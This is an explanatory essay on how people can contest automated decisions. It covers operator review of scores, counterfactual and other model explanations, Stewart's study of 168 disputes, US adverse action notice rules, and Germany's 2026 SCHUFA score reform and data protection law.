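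*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tests a different approach, in which the person makes a first estimate and sees the algorithm's advice only when the advice is likely to be more accurate. This avoids steering people who were already right. But the approach relies on past outcomes to work out whether the person or the algorithm is likely to be right, and banks don't have outcomes for the applicants they refused.

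The technical settings can matter as much as the policy. In Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers, a rule sent any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. Depending on how the same AI model was set up, the rule would have flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of the answers. At those rates, an agency with 10,000 claims would have to review between 90 and 4,100 of them. Sending reviewers only the cases on which several set-ups disagree would not be safe either, because on 191 of the 1,200 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on an answer that differed from the human coders'.

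### Which errors operators catch

Operators can catch false facts when they have other evidence to compare them with. The Allegheny workers had such evidence, though they had to overcome an obstacle to act on it. A loan officer who knows the scorecard well still needs a bank statement or a conversation with the applicant, and enough time to use it. She also has to see the case, and she may not if the bank reviews only uncertain scores.

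The evidence that operators catch mistakes is strongest when the system is missing facts. Colorado's workers had the caller's report, knew that the score didn't include it, and could act on it without asking permission. A bank could copy most of this by telling its loan officers that the scorecard omits rent, having them ask applicants about it, and letting them lend based on the answer. One trial in one county is limited evidence, and hospital visits are an indirect measure of whether a decision was right. But the trial followed professionals making real decisions and measured what happened to the children afterwards.

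Operators are poor at catching bad rules. Most can't see them from individual cases, and the hiring and banking professionals who did see one still let it influence their choices. Operators might do better if the deployer told them which rule to distrust and what to do about it. But a bank that knows which rule is bad can remove it from the scorecard, which would be more reliable than asking officers to correct for it in every file.

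## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The woman whom the bank refused has a bank statement showing that she paid her phone bill, which is what an operator would need to catch the false entry. But she has to know which entry to compare it with. A table of points would show her, but many models have thousands or millions of interacting parts, too many for a table to summarise. Researchers have therefore developed explanations that describe only how a model's results change with its inputs, but such an explanation can be entirely true and still fail to reveal an error.

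### How software computes a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations explain every automated decision with a sentence such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To produce the sentence, software looks for an altered record, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

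λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x̃, x′)

- x̃ is the record the bank holds, and x′ is an altered copy of it.
- f(x′) is the model's result for the altered copy, and y′ is the result the person wanted.
- d(x̃, x′) is the distance between the two records.
- λ sets how much it matters to reach the wanted result, compared with keeping the change small. The software raises λ until the result is close enough to y′.

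The distance adds up the changes to each entry, k, after dividing each change by how much that entry usually varies:

d(x̃, x′) = Σₖ |x̃ₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. If the middle applicant has three credit cards and a typical applicant has one more or one fewer, the MAD for cards is 1. Measuring distance this way tends to produce explanations that change only one or two entries, which makes them easier to read.

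In the loan example, let f be 1 if the bank lends and 0 if it refuses, so y′ is 1. Having two cards instead of four is a distance of 2. Most borrowers have never missed a payment, so the MAD for missed payments is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. A programmer has to substitute another number, and the table shows two possible choices.

| Altered record | Result | Distance | Sum if λ = 0.5 | Sum if λ = 10 |
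|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Two cards instead of four | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No missed payment, with MAD set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No missed payment, with MAD set to 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When λ is 0.5, the smallest sum comes from changing nothing, so the applicant gets no explanation. When λ is 10, the answer depends on the programmer's number. If that number is 1, the software picks the missed payment and she discovers the false entry, but if it is 0.2, the software picks the cards and she doesn't. The bank could unintentionally hide the error this way. If the scorecard included income, the explanation "with a higher income, you would have got the loan" could be just as true and unhelpful.

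The choice of distance measure also changed the explanations in Wachter and colleagues' tests. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades, their entrance test score and their race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, a test score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction. The researchers asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. Under a simple measure, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. Under the formula above, it was a test score of 34 with no change in grades.

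In the examples from the same tests, the counterfactuals for the two Black students included changing their race to white, so anyone who read the explanations could see that the predictions depended on race.

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people contest decisions because they narrow the search for errors. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of entries about someone, and the right to correct false data doesn't include being told which entries affected the decision. Huang and Grote's simpler remedy of showing people their records works well for the applicant's short file, but much less well for one that large. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving several varied counterfactuals. This improves the applicant's chances, but the lender still decides which ones she gets.

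### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations can't prove a decision wrong, even when they reveal something strange about the model. They distinguish two senses in which a decision can be correct. It is normatively correct if it matches what the bank wants to know, so the bank lends to someone who will repay and refuses someone who won't. It is epistemically correct if it follows from the person's true record and the true chance of repayment for people with that record, which in the earlier notation means lending only if p(x) > τ.

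If the bank lends to a woman who then unexpectedly loses her job and defaults, its decision was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. If the scorecard is sound, the decision about the applicant with the wrongly recorded missed payment was epistemically incorrect, because her true score was 630. Nobody can know whether it was also normatively incorrect, because she never had a loan to repay.

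Both standards hold the bank to its own aims. Someone who thinks a bank shouldn't consider nationality at all has an ethical objection, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

In one example from German credit data, a model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be riskier, so the model seems to have made a mistake, but the mistake could be in either decision. Perhaps the bank should have granted the smaller loan, or perhaps it should have refused both. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rejecting her was wrong.

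This was an extreme case. Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the rejected applicants for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and they used a model they had allowed to grow too complex. The model was 68% accurate on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so accepting everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often banks' models behave like this, but the logical point doesn't depend on how often they do.

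This example simplifies one of their proofs. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and its model doubles the true chance for risky applicants. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the bank rightly refuses. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52%, and the bank wrongly lends. The first applicant can rightly complain that the bank treated two similar people differently, but the bank was correct to refuse her.

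The same problem affects LIME, a method that runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a record and fits a straight line to the results. The line shows whether each fact pushes the estimate up or down. In LIME's results for the applicant who wanted 1,344, asking for more money pushed the estimate up. A model can get the direction of a fact's effect wrong and still make the right decision. If it estimates an 80% chance of repayment when the true chance is 60%, the bank should lend either way.

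Another method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. An applicant might learn that the model refuses almost everyone with her kind of bank account who wants a loan for longer than 31 months. She might object that her large savings are reason enough to lend. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Their argument is less convincing here, because if her rule about savings is correct and covers her, the refusal was wrong. But that follows from her rule alone, so she could have made the argument without the Anchor.

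They arrange the possible errors in four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| What the person can show | Name of the level | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision misjudges what she will do | Normative contestability | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| The decision misjudges her true record | Epistemic contestability | False entries, or equally good models that disagree |
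| The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | Somewhere contestability | Counterfactuals and Anchors |
| The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | Somewhere inaccuracy | LIME |

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

An explanation can most clearly show that a decision was wrong when the decision relied on a false entry. If the applicant proves that she paid the bill, and the model would have approved her corrected record, the bank has to reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To make this argument, she needs to know which facts the bank used and what the model would have decided with the correct ones. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people run the model on a limited number of altered records, which they call what-if access.

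Relevant facts that the model never considered, such as six years of rent payments, can also overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem showing that if two models each make the best possible use of their information, the one with more information makes no more mistakes on average than the other. But the theorem assumes that the bank has the extra fact about everyone, whereas applicants mention facts that help them, such as rent they have paid, and leave out facts that hurt them, such as gambling. The bank also has no model that includes rent, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such cases usually end in negotiation. They think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person.

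The last type of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Some of the choices a bank makes when it trains a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank repeats the training 100 times with different choices and gets 100 models that are about equally accurate. Seventy would refuse the applicant and 30 would lend to her. Whatever the correct decision is, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her.

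Disagreement among the models seems weaker than the other two types of evidence. If the correct decision is to refuse, the 30 models that would lend are wrong and the bank's own model is right. The disagreement shows that the refusal was partly luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at the file, but it doesn't show that the bank should have lent. It also wouldn't reveal the false missed payment, because all 100 models would use the same false record.

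### Enough for a second look

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who would have got a loan by asking for more money has a good case for a review. She can't prove that the bank should have lent to her, but she has shown a serious possibility of error.

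The lower standard seems better for deciding who gets a hearing, because the person often can't get proof until someone at the bank investigates. But that standard helps only if the reviewer investigates properly. An officer with four minutes per file and no access to other records would probably confirm the original decision.

Counterfactuals are most useful in complaints about discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, whom an employer's software rejects. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. He needs the counterfactual about race, but the software wouldn't report it because it isn't the smallest change. That counterfactual comes close to proving the wrong, because the wrong is that the result depends on race. It is much less useful if the software doesn't use race as an input but relies on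 something closely related to it, such as a postcode.

Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. An applicant might be rejected because she is a woman of colour, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With n characteristics that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

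A counterfactual can also help someone see which evidence to bring. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is a vegan. Vegans more often lack iron, which can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron, so the usual reason doesn't apply to him. His diagnosis is the kind of overlooked fact that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as grounds for reversal, and Yaojun knows to mention it because of the counterfactual. He also needs to know about iron, anaemia and his own illness, which is a lot to expect of most patients.

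### Explanations and evidence in 168 disputes

Stewart studied 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithmic decisions to find the point at which challenges fail. The disputes date from 2012 to 2025 and cover areas including jobs, housing, credit and benefits. Stewart sorted them by the five obstacles described earlier, which range from not knowing the reason for a decision to winning a challenge that nobody acts on.

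In about three-quarters of the disputes, the main obstacle was a lack of evidence, such as the input data, the system's outputs or comparable cases. It was a lack of explanation in only 7%. Of the 168 disputes, 120 had ended.

| Access to evidence | Challenge succeeded | Challenge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 10 |

The one success without evidence came from a public outcry and pressure from legislators, which led California to restore access to unemployment benefits for people it had locked out over suspected fraud. The six failures with full access were all claims against online platforms, which US law shields from liability for much of what their users post.

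The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 94% succeeded whether they received a detailed explanation or none. In one successful case, a US agency showed that a tutoring company's software rejected older job applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. The agency could see the pattern by comparing the results for many applicants, but no applicant could have learned of it from an explanation of their own rejection.

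These figures are weak evidence that giving people access would make them win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, so many hopeless disputes never reach the sample. Judges may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. Only 11 of the disputes that had ended lacked access, but the count is 13 in the study's comparison of explanations, so even the basic number is uncertain. When the study's only coder recoded 50 of the disputes two weeks later, the answer on access was the same for 47, but a second coder might have disagreed more.

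The coding may also have produced part of the result. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the people bringing the case could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were general. People with specific claims are also more likely to win for reasons other than access. The study's list of obstacles is more useful than its success rates.

### Letting people test the system

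Stewart's remedy is to let the affected person ask the questions. Under "counterfactual interrogation", anyone who receives a bad decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could change their details up to 50 times and see how the score moved, without seeing the code. The organisation would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision, so that it couldn't give them an improved one to test.

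In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, which suggests that the system is penalising her age. The employer must now justify the difference, though Maria could still lose.

Any rejected applicant could get a better score by typing in more experience or a higher income, so only some changes can count as grounds for appeal. Stewart would have regulators list changes that should not affect the decision, such as a different name or a different wording of the same qualification. A listed change would count if it turned a no into a yes or moved the person by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller movements would count if the person's score was close to the threshold, or if at least three of them pointed to a known form of discrimination.

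Someone who disputes an entry could also test what correcting it would do. The loan applicant would remove the missed payment, see her score rise from 570 to 630, and know that it was worth finding the bank statement. She would have to see her record first to know that it listed a missed payment.

The soldier whom the bank refused for moving house too often would learn less from an explanation. Without the moves, her score would have been 620 instead of 580, and she would have got the loan. This proves that she was refused because of the rule, but she would need other people's repayment records to show that the rule is wrong for soldiers.

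Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote, and Stewart all propose some form of testing by the affected person. Their reasons are similar: testing takes the choice of counterfactual away from the lender and lets people use what they know about themselves. Huang and Grote warn that people may not know which of these facts matter, just as a patient with a headache may not think to mention a change in diet, so they would provide caseworkers to suggest what to test. They also accept a limit on the number of tests, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

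Organisations could cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections and penalties. The cost of testing is uncertain. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, equivalent to about 4% of people who use credit, and Stewart expects a similarly small share of people to test decisions. Stewart estimates from the cost of handling such disputes that testing would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system, but this excludes caseworkers, who could easily cost more than the software.

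### How people receive explanations

Even specialists find the explanations that software produces today hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several kinds of explanation to experts on EU data protection law. The experts took the role of a legal adviser to a bank that was refusing credit to a customer. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

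Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for contesting a decision. They particularly disliked a chart showing which facts mattered most across all customers, because it didn't describe the customer in question. They were more positive about counterfactuals. A small majority of those who saw them thought a customer could use them to contest a refusal, but not to check whether it was lawful. One expert said the counterfactual "seems great to make a customer happy" but did nothing to help her assess discrimination. Another said customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

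Each expert considered one customer who was a bad risk and another whom the model had wrongly classed as one. Their answers hardly differed between the two. The study didn't test whether they could spot the mistake, and they probably couldn't have. A model can make a wrong prediction from an accurate file, and an explanation of the model can't reveal that the prediction is wrong. Nine experts are too few to support any conclusion about lawyers in general, and none was a customer trying to get a decision reversed.

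Other experiments measured whether explanations make a process seem fair. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) recruited participants online and varied whether a decision process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations and appeals made people rate the process as fairer, both in the information it gave and in how it reached its decisions. Yurrita Semperena found no evidence that human oversight had this effect.

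A later study by Yurrita Semperena did find that human involvement made decisions seem fairer. People's views also depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. The difference between the two studies may partly reflect how much people were told, since "a person oversees this system" could mean many different things.

Perceived fairness matters for its own sake, and people may be more willing to accept a correct refusal if they think the process was fair. But perceived fairness doesn't show whether the decision was right. To find out whether explanations expose mistakes or only calm people, researchers would have to plant errors in some of the files and count how many people found them with each kind of explanation.

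In interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita Semperena found that people's ability to contest a decision depended heavily on others, including officials and outside helpers. This supports Huang and Grote's case for caseworkers and suggests that experiments in which a person reads an explanation alone leave out much of what helps people in practice.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

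The applicant also has to trust that the explanation describes what happened. A counterfactual is easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered record and see whether the result changes. LIME is less reliable because it approximates the model with a straight line, which may fit badly.

An accurate explanation can still mislead when the organisation chooses which one to give. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking", according to Huang and Grote. An employer could truthfully tell Kenji, a rejected applicant, that he needed another year of experience, and not mention that he would also have got the job if he were white. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best conveys why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this might still be the one about experience, if experience mattered more than race. Kenji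 could then be told the main reason truthfully without learning that his race had also unlawfully counted against him.

Reasons are harder to check when a person makes the final decision. A loan officer may say that she refused an application because the applicant's job was unstable, when she actually saw a score of 570 on the screen and looked for a reason afterwards. Nobody can repeat her decision with a different score to find out. Stewart would require the organisation to justify any suspicious movement in the score, even if it says that the officer decided independently. If the score influenced her, its faults matter, and if it didn't, the organisation should explain why it uses the system at all.

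The same doubt applies to language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. A bank could ask one to assess an application and then send the applicant the reasoning. But the text may leave out what determined the answer. If the bank trained the model to avoid mentioning an applicant's nationality, for example, the written reasons would leave it out whether or not it affected the result. A better check would be to change the nationality in the file and run the model again. The bank would have to repeat the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

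## Credit scoring, where rejected applicants are told the reasons

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). This makes credit the longest test of explaining decisions to the people they affect. According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), Congress expected the reasons to help applicants improve their finances before applying again or, if the lender had relied on wrong or incomplete information, "rectify the mistake". Courts later added that having to explain a refusal would discourage lenders from discriminating.

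### What a rejected applicant receives

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't simply say that she failed to reach its qualifying score.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, covers the data used in credit decisions. Credit agencies such as Equifax collect records of people's debts and payments from banks, phone companies and others. A lender that refuses someone partly because of such a record must say so and name the agency. It must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The applicant then has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of her file. If she disputes an entry,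 the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it can't verify.

The two laws can produce explanations that suggest different remedies. Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan mainly because his income is too low for the amount he wants, and slightly because of his credit score. The key factor in his score is the number of credit cards he has. If he mistakes this for the bank's main reason, he will close his cards, apply again and get another refusal. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, therefore doesn't allow a lender to send the key factors in place of its own reasons.

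### How a lender picks the reasons

A scorecard produces a number, which the lender has to turn into a short list of reasons. The official interpretation accepts several methods. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed:

1. For each entry on the scorecard, the lender calculates the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the threshold.
2. It subtracts that average from the rejected applicant's points.
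3. It ranks the entries by how far she fell short.
4. It translates the largest shortfalls into standard phrases, known as reason codes, and prints them in the notice.

In the invented loan example, the woman scored 570 and needed 600. Suppose that applicants who narrowly passed scored 605 on average.

| Entry | Her points | Average of those who narrowly passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | +100 | +85 | +15 |
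| Credit history | +80 | +65 | +15 |
| Open credit cards | −35 | −20 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −10 | −50 |

The applicant did better than average on her job and credit history, so neither can be a reason. The notice would list the missed payment first and the credit cards second. This is better for her than a single counterfactual explanation, which might have mentioned only the cards. The bank must disclose every principal reason for the refusal, so it can't leave out the one she is most likely to dispute.

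The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against a rejected applicant. In the CFPB's example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The notice also doesn't have to name the company that reported a missed payment, so she needs her credit file to find that out. The CFPB sets no limit on the number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so if the scorecard is long, the notice might omit a false entry that ranks fifth.

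The notice also can't include facts that the scorecard omits, because the reasons must come from factors that the lender scored. Nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to mention her six years of rent payments.

If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons given to the applicant must relate to the facts the officer actually reviewed. If a borderline score sends the application to an officer who refuses it, the notice must include reasons from both the score and the officer's review. American law therefore gives the applicant some access to the operator's reasoning, but the applicant still has to rely on the officer's account of it.

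### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

When a model is too complex for a table of points, lenders use software to estimate how much each fact contributed to an applicant's score. One common method, SHAP, starts from a reference record, adds the applicant's facts in many orders, and averages how much each fact changes the score. The lender then ranks the facts and matches them to standard phrases called reason codes. The reasons given can be inaccurate if the estimate doesn't reflect the model well or the standard phrase describes the fact poorly.

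The CFPB's 2022 circular addressed the first problem. It said that a lender could not use a model so complex that the lender couldn't identify its reasons for refusing someone, and that not understanding its own model was no defence. The circular also warned that methods such as SHAP only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. This made explainability a condition for using a model, much as Vredenburgh proposed for high-stakes decisions.

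The CFPB (2024) formally published a second circular in April 2024, seven months after releasing it online. The CFPB provides a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and the circular told lenders not to tick the closest one if it wasn't accurate. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender used profession to predict income. She may respond to that phrase by sending in her payslips, when knowing the real reason would let her object to the rule. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to name the type of shop, not just write "purchasing history".

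CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal may not be final.

Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the circulars only explained existing law. The ECOA requires lenders to state reasons, and Regulation B, even after the April 2026 rule, requires those reasons to be specific. A lender that ticks the closest phrase still breaks the law, but it has less reason to expect the regulator to object. The applicant is also unlikely to object, because she can't see the model behind the phrase.

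### How many files are wrong, and what happens to disputes

Rejected applicants can use the reasons to find false entries only if they have some way to check their credit files. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, reported the best-known study of such checks in 2012. About 1,000 people went through their files from the three national credit agencies with a trained helper. Around 26% found a mistake that could affect their credit score, and 21% got at least one agency to change a file. These changes altered the scores of 13% and moved about 5% into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

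By this measure, about one person in twenty had an error serious enough to affect the terms of a loan. The rate among rejected applicants may well be higher, because a damaging error makes a refusal more likely. But the participants had someone to help them read their files, while most people who receive a notice have to read theirs alone.

The FTC later went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Of these, 84 still believed their file was wrong, and half of them planned to give up.

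Newer figures come from weaker samples. In 2024, more than 4,000 volunteers checked their credit files for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. About 44% found a mistake, and 27% found one that could harm their score. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, so these figures don't show that files have become less accurate since 2012.

Far fewer people dispute an entry than seem to have an error. By Stewart's figures, the number of disputes filed in a year is about 4% of the number of people who use credit. This isn't directly comparable with the FTC's 26%, because an error can stay in a file for years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many errors go unchallenged.

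A company that reports a mistake to a credit agency often judges the dispute about it. The CFPB reported in 2012 that credit agencies passed about 85% of disputed entries to the companies that had supplied them. If the applicant disputed her missed payment, the agency would probably ask the phone company, which could confirm it from the same faulty record without reading her bank statement.

Some later evidence suggests that persistent complaints rarely succeed. The CFPB forwards certain complaints about credit files to the three national credit agencies, which must report back on the result. In 2021 they reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of these cases, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The agencies said that some of the complaints came from firms that file them in bulk for paying customers, so the fall doesn't prove that the agencies rejected more valid complaints. In May 2025 the CFPB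 withdrew its circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a dispute, although the FCRA still requires one.

No study appears to isolate the effect of adverse action notices. Every lender must send them, so researchers have no similar group of rejected applicants who received none. The FTC measured errors in credit files but did not measure whether notices led applicants to find them.

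The closest evidence on recourse comes from an experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman emailed some of them reminders to look at their credit score, and those people were later less likely to have overdue accounts. So information about a score can help people become better borrowers, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps them overturn a wrong refusal. Nobody knows how many refusals the rejection notices have corrected in fifty years.

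### Germany's score that people can add up

The German credit agency SCHUFA has tried to make the score itself understandable. On 17 March 2026, after losing the 2023 court case over its scores, it introduced a new score based on twelve criteria. The previous method used about 250 data points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. People can look up their data and new score in a free online account before they apply for anything, whereas an American notice arrives only after a refusal.

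Each criterion has its own points, and the total runs from 100 to 999. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists them all.

| Criterion | Points | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None on record |
| Account and card inquiries in the past year | 0–117 | None |
| Other inquiries in the past year | 0–99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years |
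| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or three years at most |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | A current mortgage or a guarantee |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Completed |
| Age of newest flexible credit line | 0–36 | No credit line, or one over two years old |
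| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | A loan properly repaid |

A hypothetical case shows how two of the criteria work together. A woman has had a bank account for ten years but never a credit card. SCHUFA gives her 24 points for having no card, because she has none that could pose a risk. She also gets the full 117 points for inquiries. She then applies for her first card, and the bank asks SCHUFA about her.

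| Time | Oldest card | Inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | 24 | 117 | 141 |
| Just after she gets the card | 0 | 82 | 82 |
| Seven months later | 14 | 82 | 96 |
| Just over a year later | 23 | 117 | 140 |
| Just over five years later | 59 | 117 | 176 |

Getting the card lowers her score by 59 points at first, and the score takes more than a year to recover. If she plans to apply for a car loan, she can see that she should do so before getting the card. A second inquiry would reduce her inquiry points from 82 to 44, and a third to zero. But SCHUFA counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, so she can compare offers without losing points for each.

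The published points would also let a person see how much a false entry lowers her score. Someone with no payment defaults gets 264 points, while someone who has just settled one gets 100. A false record of a recently settled default would therefore lower her score by 164 points, more than any other criterion is worth. If the false record is of an unpaid default, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company why. Either way, she can find the false entry in her account without understanding any statistics.

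### Points that people can count but not change

A person can know exactly why her score is low and still be unable to raise it. The points for three criteria, worth up to 244 of the 999 in total, increase only with time: the age of the oldest bank contract, the age of the oldest credit card and the time at the current address. A 22-year-old can't have had a credit card for 15 years, however reliably he pays his bills.

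SCHUFA's address criterion is a German example of the bad rule that penalizes frequent movers. A soldier who has lived in the same home for 20 years loses 94 points when the army transfers her. She can calculate the exact penalty, but she can't avoid it because she can't refuse the transfer. SCHUFA justifies the criterion with statistics showing that people who have recently moved are more likely to have payment difficulties. That may be true on average but not for soldiers.

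Applicants can do better on some criteria without becoming better borrowers. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, warned in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) that people might stay where they live to protect their scores, which wouldn't make them pay their bills any more punctually. Vredenburgh's reply about gaming holds when an applicant pays off a debt, but not when an applicant turns down a job in another city to avoid moving.

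Publishing the points is still useful when nobody can change them because, as with Robodebt, people can publicly challenge a rule once they know what it is. A challenge succeeds only if SCHUFA or lawmakers respond.

### Accuracy and slow adoption

A simpler score could do more harm than good if it predicted repayment less well, because lenders would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who couldn't. Huertas reports that SCHUFA says its new score is still highly accurate and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. But he warns that twelve criteria may distinguish less finely between borrowers, and that lenders may need to add other data.

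SCHUFA also says that 83% of people stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. These figures measure how closely the new score matches the old one, not how accurate either is. If both scores underrate soldiers, a soldier who stays in the same class is still underrated. To measure any loss of accuracy, an outside researcher would need to apply both scores to the same past borrowers and compare how well each predicted who defaulted.

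The loss of accuracy could be small, because many of the 250 data points probably overlapped and lenders don't rely on SCHUFA alone. A bank that also checks income can make up for some of what the score omits. But the applicant then can't work out the bank's decision by adding up her SCHUFA points, because she doesn't know how the bank weighs her income.

Most companies weren't using the new score when it appeared. According to SCHUFA, about 25% of the companies that had bought its industry scores had switched, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% to switch by the end of 2026, including 25 of the largest 100. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so SCHUFA is allowing until the end of 2028 for the change.

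SCHUFA advertises that individuals and companies now see the same score, but during the transition this is true only if the company has switched to the new score. A woman might calculate that she has 720 points and then get a refusal based on an older score she has never seen. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia makes this criticism in Jäger's article. Until the switch is complete, a person who wants to understand a refusal first has to ask which score the company used.

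### What people complained about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses complaints that people brought to consumer advice centres from March to May 2026. The federation selected detailed accounts of especially striking cases, so the analysis shows what can go wrong even when a score's rules are public, but not how common any problem is.

Some people said their score had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but only 695 points. None of the twelve criteria covers savings, and explaining the points would not add them to the score. Others objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank account, and one asked what his home had to do with his finances.

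People also reported that asking SCHUFA for help had achieved little. Some received general information about the method instead of an answer about their own case, and one said he had received no reply. Another found that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address. He knew which entry was wrong and could look up how it counted against him, but SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. A better explanation would not have helped him, because the obstacle was the price of proving his address.

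SCHUFA has responded to some of the criticism. It says it has halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% of its old bank score to about 20% of the new one. The published points support the second figure, since the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points. SCHUFA also says that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in the "good" or "excellent" class, and that a low score can now improve quickly. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for account switching. None of this resolves the case of the man with the wrong address, whose problem is with the correction process rather than the formula.

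### Section 37a

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, also changed the law, passing section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The section took effect on 20 November. The committee text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) allows companies to base automated decisions on scores only under certain conditions.

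Anyone who produces such a score must, on request, tell the person:

- which of her data and which criteria went into it
- the relative weight of the criteria that influenced it most
- how meaningful her particular score is
- what scores it has produced about her and who received them

She can also contest a decision based on the score, give her own view and have a person decide. These rights don't depend on whether a company has switched to SCHUFA's new score, so they should help people whom companies still judge by the old ones. However, vzbv questions whether the law reliably covers every outside credit score.

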